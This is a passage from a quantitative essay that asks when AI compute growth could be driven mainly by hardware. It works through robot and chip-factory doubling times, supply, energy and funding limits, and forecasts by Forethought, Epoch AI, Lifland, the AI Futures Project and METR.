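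The tenfold figure combines three rough factors. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Moving office workers into physical jobs might double output again. Using 2 for individual workers, the product is 2 × 3 × 2 = 12. These gains probably wouldn't all be available in full. Some firms are more productive because they have better equipment, which advice from an AI can't supply. Chip factories already rely heavily on machines, so the gain there would probably be smaller than on a building site.

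In the second stage, robots replace human physical labour and can make more robots. A group of factories could reproduce the whole system by making the parts for one another's machines, so no single machine would need to copy itself. The third stage uses microscopic machines, which could in theory multiply much faster. Forethought bases its upper speed limits on animal populations, which can double in days for fruit flies and in about six weeks for rats. This stage depends on technology that doesn't exist, so it has little bearing on the next few five-year periods.

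Forethought estimates the second stage's initial doubling time in two ways, both assuming today's physical technology and cheap, abundant AI to run it. One starts from American manufacturing, which in 2022 produced value equal to about 48 percent of its physical capital. If all of that output were new capital, the stock would double in about two years. Human labour makes up roughly half the cost of new capital, which would lengthen the doubling time, but automated factories could shorten it by running day and night. Better management by AI might cut it by a further factor of two to four, to roughly a year or less.

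The other estimate is based on how quickly a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would do work worth $240,000 a year. It might cost $100,000 to make, so it would pay for itself in five months. Forethought raises this estimate to between one and two years because the price of a robot today covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. Doubling the number of robots in a year would mean building new factories within that year, instead of spreading their cost over ten years. Cheaper AI labour lowers the estimate to about a year.

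Forethought gives this second method less weight. Its summaries also differ, with a doubling time of about a year in the main text and "a few years" in part of the appendix. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in number about every two years while demand was strong, so two years is the safer assumption for early growth.

The doubling time could shorten as robots become cheaper to make. From experience in other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles. This range makes an enormous difference. Suppose the doubling time starts at one year and halves after a set number of doublings:

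| Doublings before the growth rate doubles | Growth in robots over five years |
|---|---|
| 5 | 32× |
| 3 | 256× |
| 1 | infinite after two years |

The last result is impossible, so something outside the calculation, such as construction time or the supply of materials, would limit the speed of growth.

### Materials, energy, robots and rules

Critics of the idea that industry could expand itself point out that robots would need land, energy, metals and other materials to build factories. Labour and materials are complements, so the prices of these inputs would rise steeply if cheap robot labour increased demand for them.

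*The Industrial Explosion* argues in its footnotes that shortages of materials have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes, used less or improved their mining methods. The human body also shows that a capable machine can consist mostly of common elements such as carbon, oxygen and nitrogen. This argument is reasonable for the long run but weaker over five years, because opening a mine or developing a substitute can take much of that time. The estimate from American manufacturing also leaves out much of the capital in mines and power stations, which would have to grow along with the factories.

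Energy sets a firmer limit. *The Industrial Explosion* accepts that Earth would become uninhabitable if industry on it released much more heat than the planet receives from the Sun. It calculates that 5 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power about 10^14 humanoid robots, a billion times the number ever built. Industry is far from that limit, and a nearer constraint is how fast it can add power stations and transmission lines. If AI computing draws 30 gigawatts and the number of chips grows 32-fold with no change in power per chip, it would need 960 gigawatts.

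The small stock of robots would limit growth at first. Going from 100,000 humanoid robots to 100 million takes ten doublings, or ten years at one doubling a year. Forethought responds that manufacturers could switch existing factories to making robots, as they might if robots were much more profitable than their current products. Robots then wouldn't have to build everything from scratch for the first few doublings. Specialised machines could also do much of the work, since a factory designed for automation doesn't need humanoid robots.

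Doubling the number of robots would not necessarily double the number of chip factories, because a chip factory needs specialised equipment and a shortage of one essential machine can delay the whole plant. If automation makes nine tenths of a construction project instantaneous and leaves the last tenth as slow as before, the project goes only ten times faster. Forethought recognises that one slow type of capital could delay everything else. It expects AI to be applied to the slowest steps as the easier ones are finished, but doesn't estimate how long it would take to copy a chip factory.

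Governments could slow all of this. Cunningham and colleagues say that political and regulatory constraints could substantially delay the use of AI even after it is technically able to improve itself. Factories, mines and power lines are much easier to block than software. Forethought thinks that growth involving all three loops might move to countries with strong industrial bases and more permissive rules, such as China and the Gulf states. But advanced chip production depends on companies in several countries, including Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands, so moving the factories would not remove every obstacle.

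### A worked example over five years

Take a case in which automated factories double the number of AI chips each year, while AI-designed chips double in price-performance every two years. The price of a chip stays the same, so all the gain in price-performance comes from speed. Over five years:

more chips: 2^5 = 32×

better chips: 2^(5/2) = 5.7×

computing capacity: 32 × 5.7 = 181×

On a logarithmic scale, the extra chips account for two thirds of the growth and the better chips for one third. Keeping the price fixed avoids double counting. If automation made the same chip cheaper, price-performance would rise without any change in design, and some of the extra chips would result from the lower price.

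The 181-fold total passes the hundredfold mark for physical compute, but it depends on both loops starting promptly:

| Case | More chips | Better chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both loops run for five years | 32× | 5.7× | 181× |
| Chip numbers start doubling a year late | 16× | 5.7× | 91× |
| Chip numbers double every two years | 5.7× | 5.7× | 32× |
| Chip designs stop improving | 32× | 1× | 32× |

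In the second row, the number of chips stays flat for the first year. That one-year delay is enough to miss the threshold, and a new chip factory can take longer than a year to build.

The example grows 2.83-fold a year, slower than the world's stock of AI chips, which has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Automated industry would not need to exceed that rate to matter, because the recent growth came mostly from rising budgets, which cannot keep multiplying for long unless the economy grows with them.

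The result also depends on how fast software improves. If robots and AI-designed chips raise the world's computing capacity 181-fold in five years while software efficiency triples each year, software efficiency grows 243-fold and the hardware share is just under 49 percent. The period would then narrowly fail even the broad reading. If software efficiency doubled each year instead, the hardware share would be 60 percent.

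## When a future hardware-driven five-year period could fall

Companies can expand AI hardware for several more years without automated factories by spending more on chips, buildings and electricity, though forecasters disagree about how long this can last. If compute growth slows as in one detailed forecast from 2025, and software keeps improving threefold a year, the last five-year period in which hardware supplies most of the gain is 2026–2030. A later hardware-driven period would probably require AI and robots to design and build much of the hardware.

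### Supply limits to 2030

Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argues that training compute, inference compute, investment, data, hardware and energy can all keep growing exponentially until 2030. It lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for a break in the trend. Even if this growth is feasible, whether it happens also depends on what companies order and how quickly suppliers can deliver.

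The largest buyers still plan to grow quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts of datacentre capacity in 2027, up from 1.9 GW in 2025. If that means 12 GW by the end of 2027, its capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

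If chip efficiency again improves about 1.8-fold in two years, 2.5-fold annual growth in power will produce about 3.4-fold annual growth in computing. OpenAI would then have the equivalent of about 19 million H100s, roughly as many as chip makers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

OpenAI's stock of AI chips can grow faster than the world's total only for a while. OpenAI had about a tenth of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, so acquiring all the rest would give it only about ten times as many. In the longer run, its growth depends on how many chips factories can make.

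Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that growth in the world's AI computing capacity, historically 3.4-fold a year and now about 2.2-fold, will fall to 1.25-fold by 2031. The main reason is a bottleneck in extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on advanced chips. If annual growth falls in equal steps from 2.2-fold in 2026 to 1.25-fold in 2031, capacity will grow about 19-fold over 2026–2030 and 11-fold over 2027–2031. Both figures are far below the strict threshold of 100-fold. A memory shortage could lower them further, since factories cannot finish an AI chip without memory.

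A shortage of electricity may stop training runs from growing at around the same time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimated that the largest runs could grow by about another 10,000-fold before reaching power and other limits. At 4.5-fold growth a year, they would reach that point in about six years, around 2031. Even with enough power, growth could be stopped by a shortage of chips or data, or by delays in moving information through such large systems.

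Construction times also affect how fast compute can grow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that AI developers once needed to rent only small amounts of compute. By the 2020s they had to buy tens of thousands of chips, which took long negotiations, and further growth requires new datacentres and chip factories. A developer that doesn't want to risk a thousandfold expansion all at once can expand tenfold and use the results to decide whether to continue. Compute grows tenfold a year if each of these steps takes one year, but only 2.2-fold a year if each takes three.

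A hundredfold increase takes two tenfold steps, so each must take no more than two and a half years to fit into a five-year period. A gigawatt-scale datacentre already takes about two years to build, which leaves about six months to train a model and judge the results. Local opposition can use up that time by delaying a building permit or a power line. Companies can save time by ordering the next datacentre before they have results from the last one, but this risks much more money.

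Money could run short before any physical input does. The essay *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding cannot keep growing at its current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. Without that success, repeating this decade's growth in pre-training compute would take until about 2050.

If AI does earn enough, hardware growth could pay for itself. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI raises economic output, the output pays for more training compute and data, and these lead to better AI. The loop can work without any improvement in algorithms. It sustains acceleration by itself if

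(effect of capability on output) × (effect of compute and data on capability) > 1

Each effect is the percentage change that follows from a 1 percent increase. For example, if 1 percent more compute and data raises capability by 0.5 percent, then 1 percent more capability must raise output by more than 2 percent. Individual AI companies already benefit from this loop, because one company can buy more chips without raising their price much. The whole industry cannot when chip factories are full, because extra spending raises chip prices instead of chip production.

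### Lifland's forecast

In May 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, made a rough forecast that the training compute of the leading models would grow 4.5-fold a year from 2025 to 2027. Growth would then slow from 4.5-fold to 1.55-fold a year between 2028 and 2031. He took the 1.55-fold figure from other forecasters' projections of the pace after about 2028.

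Lifland saw several reasons for growth to slow. Training runs would stop getting longer, and developers would move more of their compute into reinforcement learning, which is harder to scale up. He also expected annual growth in the number of researchers at the leading companies to fall from about 50 percent to 10 percent over a few years from 2028, which would slow the software progress that human researchers make. His best guess for recent software progress was 6.3-fold a year, higher than the direct measurements because he added an allowance for methods that work better in larger runs.

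At 1.55-fold a year, physical compute grows only 8.9-fold in five years. Hardware must grow more than tenfold to account for most of a hundredfold gain, so any five-year period of hundredfold growth that falls entirely after the slowdown would be mainly software-driven, with software improving at least 11-fold.

Five-year periods that begin before 2031 include some of the years of faster growth. The table below assumes that growth, measured in orders of magnitude, falls in equal steps from 2028 to 2031 and then stays at 1.55-fold a year.

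| Period | Growth in physical compute | Hardware leads if software improves by less than |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–2029 | 830× | 3.8× a year |
| 2026–2030 | 370× | 3.3× a year |
| 2027–2031 | 130× | 2.6× a year |
| 2028–2032 | 44× | 2.1× a year |
| 2029–2033 | 20× | 1.8× a year |
| 2030–2034 | 12× | 1.6× a year |
| 2031–2035 | 8.9× | No rate gives 100× with hardware ahead |

If software improves threefold a year, 2026–2030 is the last period to qualify, with a hardware share of 52 percent. At Lifland's rate of 6.3-fold, no period qualifies, because hardware contributes only 45 percent even while compute is still growing 4.5-fold a year. The strict reading requires physical compute alone to grow 100-fold, so no period starting after 2027 can meet it.

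A period can also fail because software improves too slowly. In 2030–2034, physical compute grows about 12-fold, so software must improve at least 8.6-fold for the total to reach 100-fold. Software must also grow more slowly than hardware, which leaves a narrow range of about 1.54-fold to 1.63-fold a year.

### Later revisions by the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project published its compute projections in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimated future production by looking for bottlenecks in the chip supply chain. The group expected the world's AI computing to draw 435 GW by 2030. Europe 2031 bases its lower projection on that work but assumes slower growth, which it describes as consistent with the group's forthcoming estimates.

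*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) projects slower growth in the leading AI company's compute and staff than the group's earlier model did. It lists chip production, investment, recruitment and energy as possible limits. The slower growth delayed the group's median date for fully automated coding by about a year. In most of the model's simulations, software accounts for the majority of progress towards artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do almost everything people can.

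AI Futures Project's forecasts for AI capability then moved earlier again. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's median date for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) still uses the compute projections from December 2025, so the earlier dates don't mean that the group expected more hardware. However, one of its three forecasters now expects more spending on AI infrastructure than he did in December.

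These models also leave out the automation of chip research and production, so the forecasters adjust for it by judgement. In December 2025, one raised his probability of superintelligence arriving within three years of automated coding from 43 to 60 percent, partly because AI might speed up hardware and the wider economy. Another wrote in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that including automated hardware research would make it quite unlikely that AI would take five years or more to get from automated coding to the level of top human experts. Neither adjustment includes a date for the first automated chip factory.

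### If software slows down with hardware

Holding software at threefold a year while compute growth falls by two thirds may be unrealistic, since research needs compute for experiments. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume that experimental compute is the only input that limits software research. In the long run, software then grows in proportion to experimental compute:

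software growth = (λ / β) × growth in experimental compute

Both growth rates are in logarithms. λ measures how much faster research goes when it has more compute, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If experimental and training compute grow at the same rate, the hardware share is

1 / (1 + λ / β)

The growth rate of compute does not appear in this formula, so the hardware share stays the same when that growth slows. In an appendix, the three authors cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ / β at OpenAI. That value gives a hardware share of 51 percent. Effective compute then grows 100-fold in five years if physical compute grows about 10.6-fold, or 1.6-fold a year.

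On Lifland's compute path, every period up to 2030–2034 would therefore meet the broad reading, compared with only those up to 2026–2030 if software stays at threefold. The 2031–2035 period would fail because effective compute would grow only about 72-fold. If λ / β were slightly higher, at 1.05 instead of 0.95, the hardware share would be 49 percent and every period would fail.

The model also assumes that AI researchers could not greatly speed up software progress without more compute. The appendix relaxes this assumption a little by adding human researchers as a second input. With the number of researchers growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would slow the growth of AI time horizons by about 45 percent, instead of the 50 percent in the main model.

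Whitfill, Snodin and Becker use the main model to estimate how much a slowdown would delay progress. They start from OpenAI's spending forecasts, which imply that its compute growth slows from about 2028. In the model, this delays AI that can complete month-long software tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033, and AI that can complete them 80 percent of the time by seven years. These delays include hardware's effect on software research, so a long delay doesn't imply that hardware has a large log share. With the appendix's estimate, that share is only 51 percent in the same model.

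### Gradual, bumpy and rapid growth

A new hardware-driven period could begin after the slowdown if AI and robots start to expand chip production. Its timing depends on whether software progresses rapidly first. In their Forethought essay on feedback loops, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe three plausible scenarios and put the chance that AI-run software research could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 percent, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles.

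In the gradual scenario, progress accelerates only once AI and robots have automated software research, chip design and chip production. It begins at about the pace of 2020–2024, because new factories take years to build, and eventually becomes extremely fast. In the bumpy scenario, software improves about a thousandfold in a burst and then slows, and hardware growth accelerates later. In the rapid scenario, software improves a millionfold or more within months. The resulting technology shortens the delays in building hardware, so hardware growth speeds up before software has noticeably slowed.

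Forethought gives no yearly growth rates for the scenarios, so the rates below are illustrative. Most are based on hardware growing 2.83-fold a year, as in the earlier example where the number of chips doubles every year and each chip's speed doubles every two years.

| Scenario and period | Physical compute | Software efficiency | Hardware share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual, first five years | 181× | 243× | 49% | Fails |
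| Gradual, after chip production speeds up | 5,800× | 243× | 61% | Automation |
| Bumpy, including the burst | 181× | 2,070× | 41% | Fails |
| Bumpy, after the burst | 181× | 2.5× | 85% | Automation |
| Rapid, including the burst | 100× | 1,000,000× | 25% | Fails |

In the gradual rows, software improves threefold a year, so the first period repeats the earlier example. In the second period, the number of chips doubles every six months instead of every year, which raises hardware growth to about 5.7-fold a year, well above software growth. The extra chips could also speed up software research, and if software then improved more than 5.7-fold a year, the period would no longer count as hardware-driven.

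The gradual scenario may not be very likely. Forethought estimates a 75 percent chance of acceleration without automated chip production and a 90 percent chance with it, which leaves about 15 percent for cases that need all three loops.

In the bumpy example, software improves 1,000-fold in one year and then 1.2-fold a year. A period that includes the burst gets four more years of slow software progress:

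software: 1,000 × 1.2^4 ≈ 2,070×

hardware: 2.83^5 ≈ 181×

hardware share: 2.26 / (2.26 + 3.32) ≈ 41%

A period that starts after the burst has the same hardware growth, but software improves only 2.5-fold, so effective compute grows about 450-fold and the hardware share rises to 85 percent. The result could therefore depend on the start date. If software improves at a steady rate during the burst year, a period passes if it starts five months into that year but not if it starts four months in.

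The later period also depends on automated production starting promptly. Suppose that after the burst, companies take two years to build the first automated factories. Compute grows at Lifland's rate of 1.55-fold a year during those two years, then 2.83-fold a year for the next three. Over the five years, physical compute grows about 54-fold and effective compute 135-fold. This meets the broad reading, with a hardware share of 81 percent, but not the strict one. If automated production never starts and compute grows 1.55-fold a year for all five years, effective compute grows only 22-fold.

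A hundredfold increase in hardware is a much smaller part of the total in the rapid scenario. If software improves a millionfold, it contributes six orders of magnitude while hardware contributes two. Even 10,000-fold hardware growth would account for only 40 percent of the total. For hardware to contribute more than software in a period that includes the burst, it would need to grow more than a millionfold in five years, doubling every three months.

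Growth on that scale would probably need far more electricity. Even with the 200-fold efficiency gain left in current transistors and the hundredfold larger share of electricity that Forethought estimates, a millionfold increase in computing would require enough new power stations to raise electricity generation 50-fold.

Hardware could still lead after the software burst ends, for the same reason as in the bumpy case. Software would have little room left to improve, while AI could keep designing better chips and robots could keep building more of them.

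### What other forecasts imply about hardware

MacAskill and Moorhouse give estimates for two different decades. The first starts in 2025 and has two scenarios, a moderate one without a software feedback loop and a rapid one with it. The second starts when AI systems together match the research effort of all human researchers. The hardware shares in the last column follow from their totals.

| Decade and scenario | Training compute | Algorithms | Hardware share |
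|---|---|---|---|
| From 2025, moderate | 10,000× | 1,000× | 57% |
| From 2025, rapid | 10,000× | 1,000,000,000× | 31% |
| After research parity, conservative | No growth | 10,000× | 0% |
| After research parity, aggressive | 1,000× | 10,000,000× | 30% |

The hardware share is above half only in the moderate scenario, for which MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed that algorithms would keep improving in the same proportion to compute as they do now. They put current growth at 4.5-fold a year for compute and threefold for algorithmic efficiency. At those rates, algorithms improve 5.4-fold with each tenfold increase in compute, and about 1,000-fold with a 10,000-fold increase. The result therefore carries today's hardware share forward and is not independent evidence for that share.

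The current hardware share also depends on what counts as software. MacAskill and Moorhouse's table includes only training efficiency, but they also cite an informal estimate from Anthropic that post-training improvements add another threefold gain a year. Including that gain lowers the hardware share from 58 to 41 percent.

The ten-year totals do not show when the growth happens. If 10,000-fold growth is spread evenly, compute grows 100-fold in each half of the decade, just enough for the strict reading. But if compute keeps growing 4.5-fold a year until it reaches the limit, it grows more than 1,800-fold in the first five years and 5.4-fold in the second, so only the first five years would qualify.

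The conservative scenario for the decade after research parity assumes that power limits have already stopped training runs from growing. Even in the aggressive scenario, hardware contributes less than a third of the growth, although training compute increases a thousandfold. Hardware could still contribute a larger share of AI's total research effort, because companies would also use new chips to run more copies of each model. In the aggressive scenario, inference compute for this purpose grows 10,000-fold.

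METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) reports a pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, of eight people with experience in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with strong records in general forecasting. The respondents estimated the probability that growth in effective compute would triple, with effective compute rising by as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The median was 20 percent among the experts and 8 percent among the superforecasters.

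Neither figure is the probability of a hardware-driven period. Both groups thought that physical compute was unlikely to accelerate significantly, and that improvements after the main training stage were the most likely to speed up. The size of the jump explains why. If physical compute grew 4.5-fold and software threefold a year between 2018 and 2024, effective compute grew about 6 million-fold in those six years. To supply half of the same increase in two years, physical compute would have to grow about 2,500-fold, or 50-fold a year. At 5-fold a year, it would supply only about a fifth.

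A tripling would therefore make a hardware-driven period before 2029 less likely. Even if physical compute kept growing 5-fold a year for all five years, its total growth would be smaller than the software gain in those two years alone.

The groups disagreed far more about physical effects. METR also asked about four extreme events, including changes in world energy use as large as a doubling within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18 percent for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent, partly because they expected physical barriers to prevent rapid change. Such a doubling would suggest automated industry was expanding very quickly. But AI computing could grow 100-fold without doubling world energy use, because it starts from a small share of the total and chips are becoming more efficient.

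The medians are fragile because they come from only 18 participants, and answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude. METR also found signs that some participants understood the definition of effective compute differently.

### Signs that such a period has begun

The simplest indicator to watch is how long the world's AI computing capacity takes to double. It has recently taken about seven months, and will take about 19 months if growth falls to 1.55-fold a year. Capacity has to double every nine months on average to meet the strict reading, so if the doubling time fell back below nine months after a slowdown, that would be a strong sign that a new period had begun.

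Comparing capacity with spending would help show why capacity grew. Suppose capacity grows 2.5-fold in a year while spending on chips grows 1.3-fold. Each dollar then buys about 1.9 times as much computing, well above the usual improvement of 1.3- to 1.5-fold a year. Automation could be the reason, although chip makers could also have cut their profit margins. If spending grows as fast as capacity, bigger budgets are the more likely explanation.

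Factory construction times would show whether production could keep accelerating. If they fell from three years to one, five years would allow up to five rounds of expansion instead of one. Construction time should be measured from the start of work on the site until the factory reaches full output, because an empty building adds no computing. The time needed to build lithography machines should also be measured, since a quickly built factory may still have to wait for them. Even if these times don't shorten, companies can expand faster by building many factories at once, but they then need more workers and equipment.

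The share of construction work done by robots is useful only alongside the hours of human work per megawatt, which should fall if robots are replacing people. The same measurement matters in factories that make chip equipment, because human labour there could limit the whole industry. AI that directs human builders could also speed up construction, so a shorter building time does not prove that robots did the work.

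Researchers could measure software progress separately by training models with the same amount of physical compute each year and comparing their capabilities. They would need to do this at several scales, since some improvements appear only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues also ask AI companies to publish the training compute of models released since 2024, which would make it easier to tell whether a sudden rise in capability came from better methods or more compute.

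A test of AI systems' research ability could give early warning of a software burst. In the METR survey, the superforecasters' median probability of a tripling was 8 percent, or 18 percent if AI systems did better than human researchers on month-long open-ended projects. A burst would lower the hardware share of any five-year period that included it, but it could provide the AI needed to automate chip design and factories.

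If physical compute grows only 1.55-fold a year for the first two years of a five-year period, it must grow about 3.5-fold a year for the next three to grow 100-fold overall. That is slightly faster than the world's stock of AI chips has grown since 2022.
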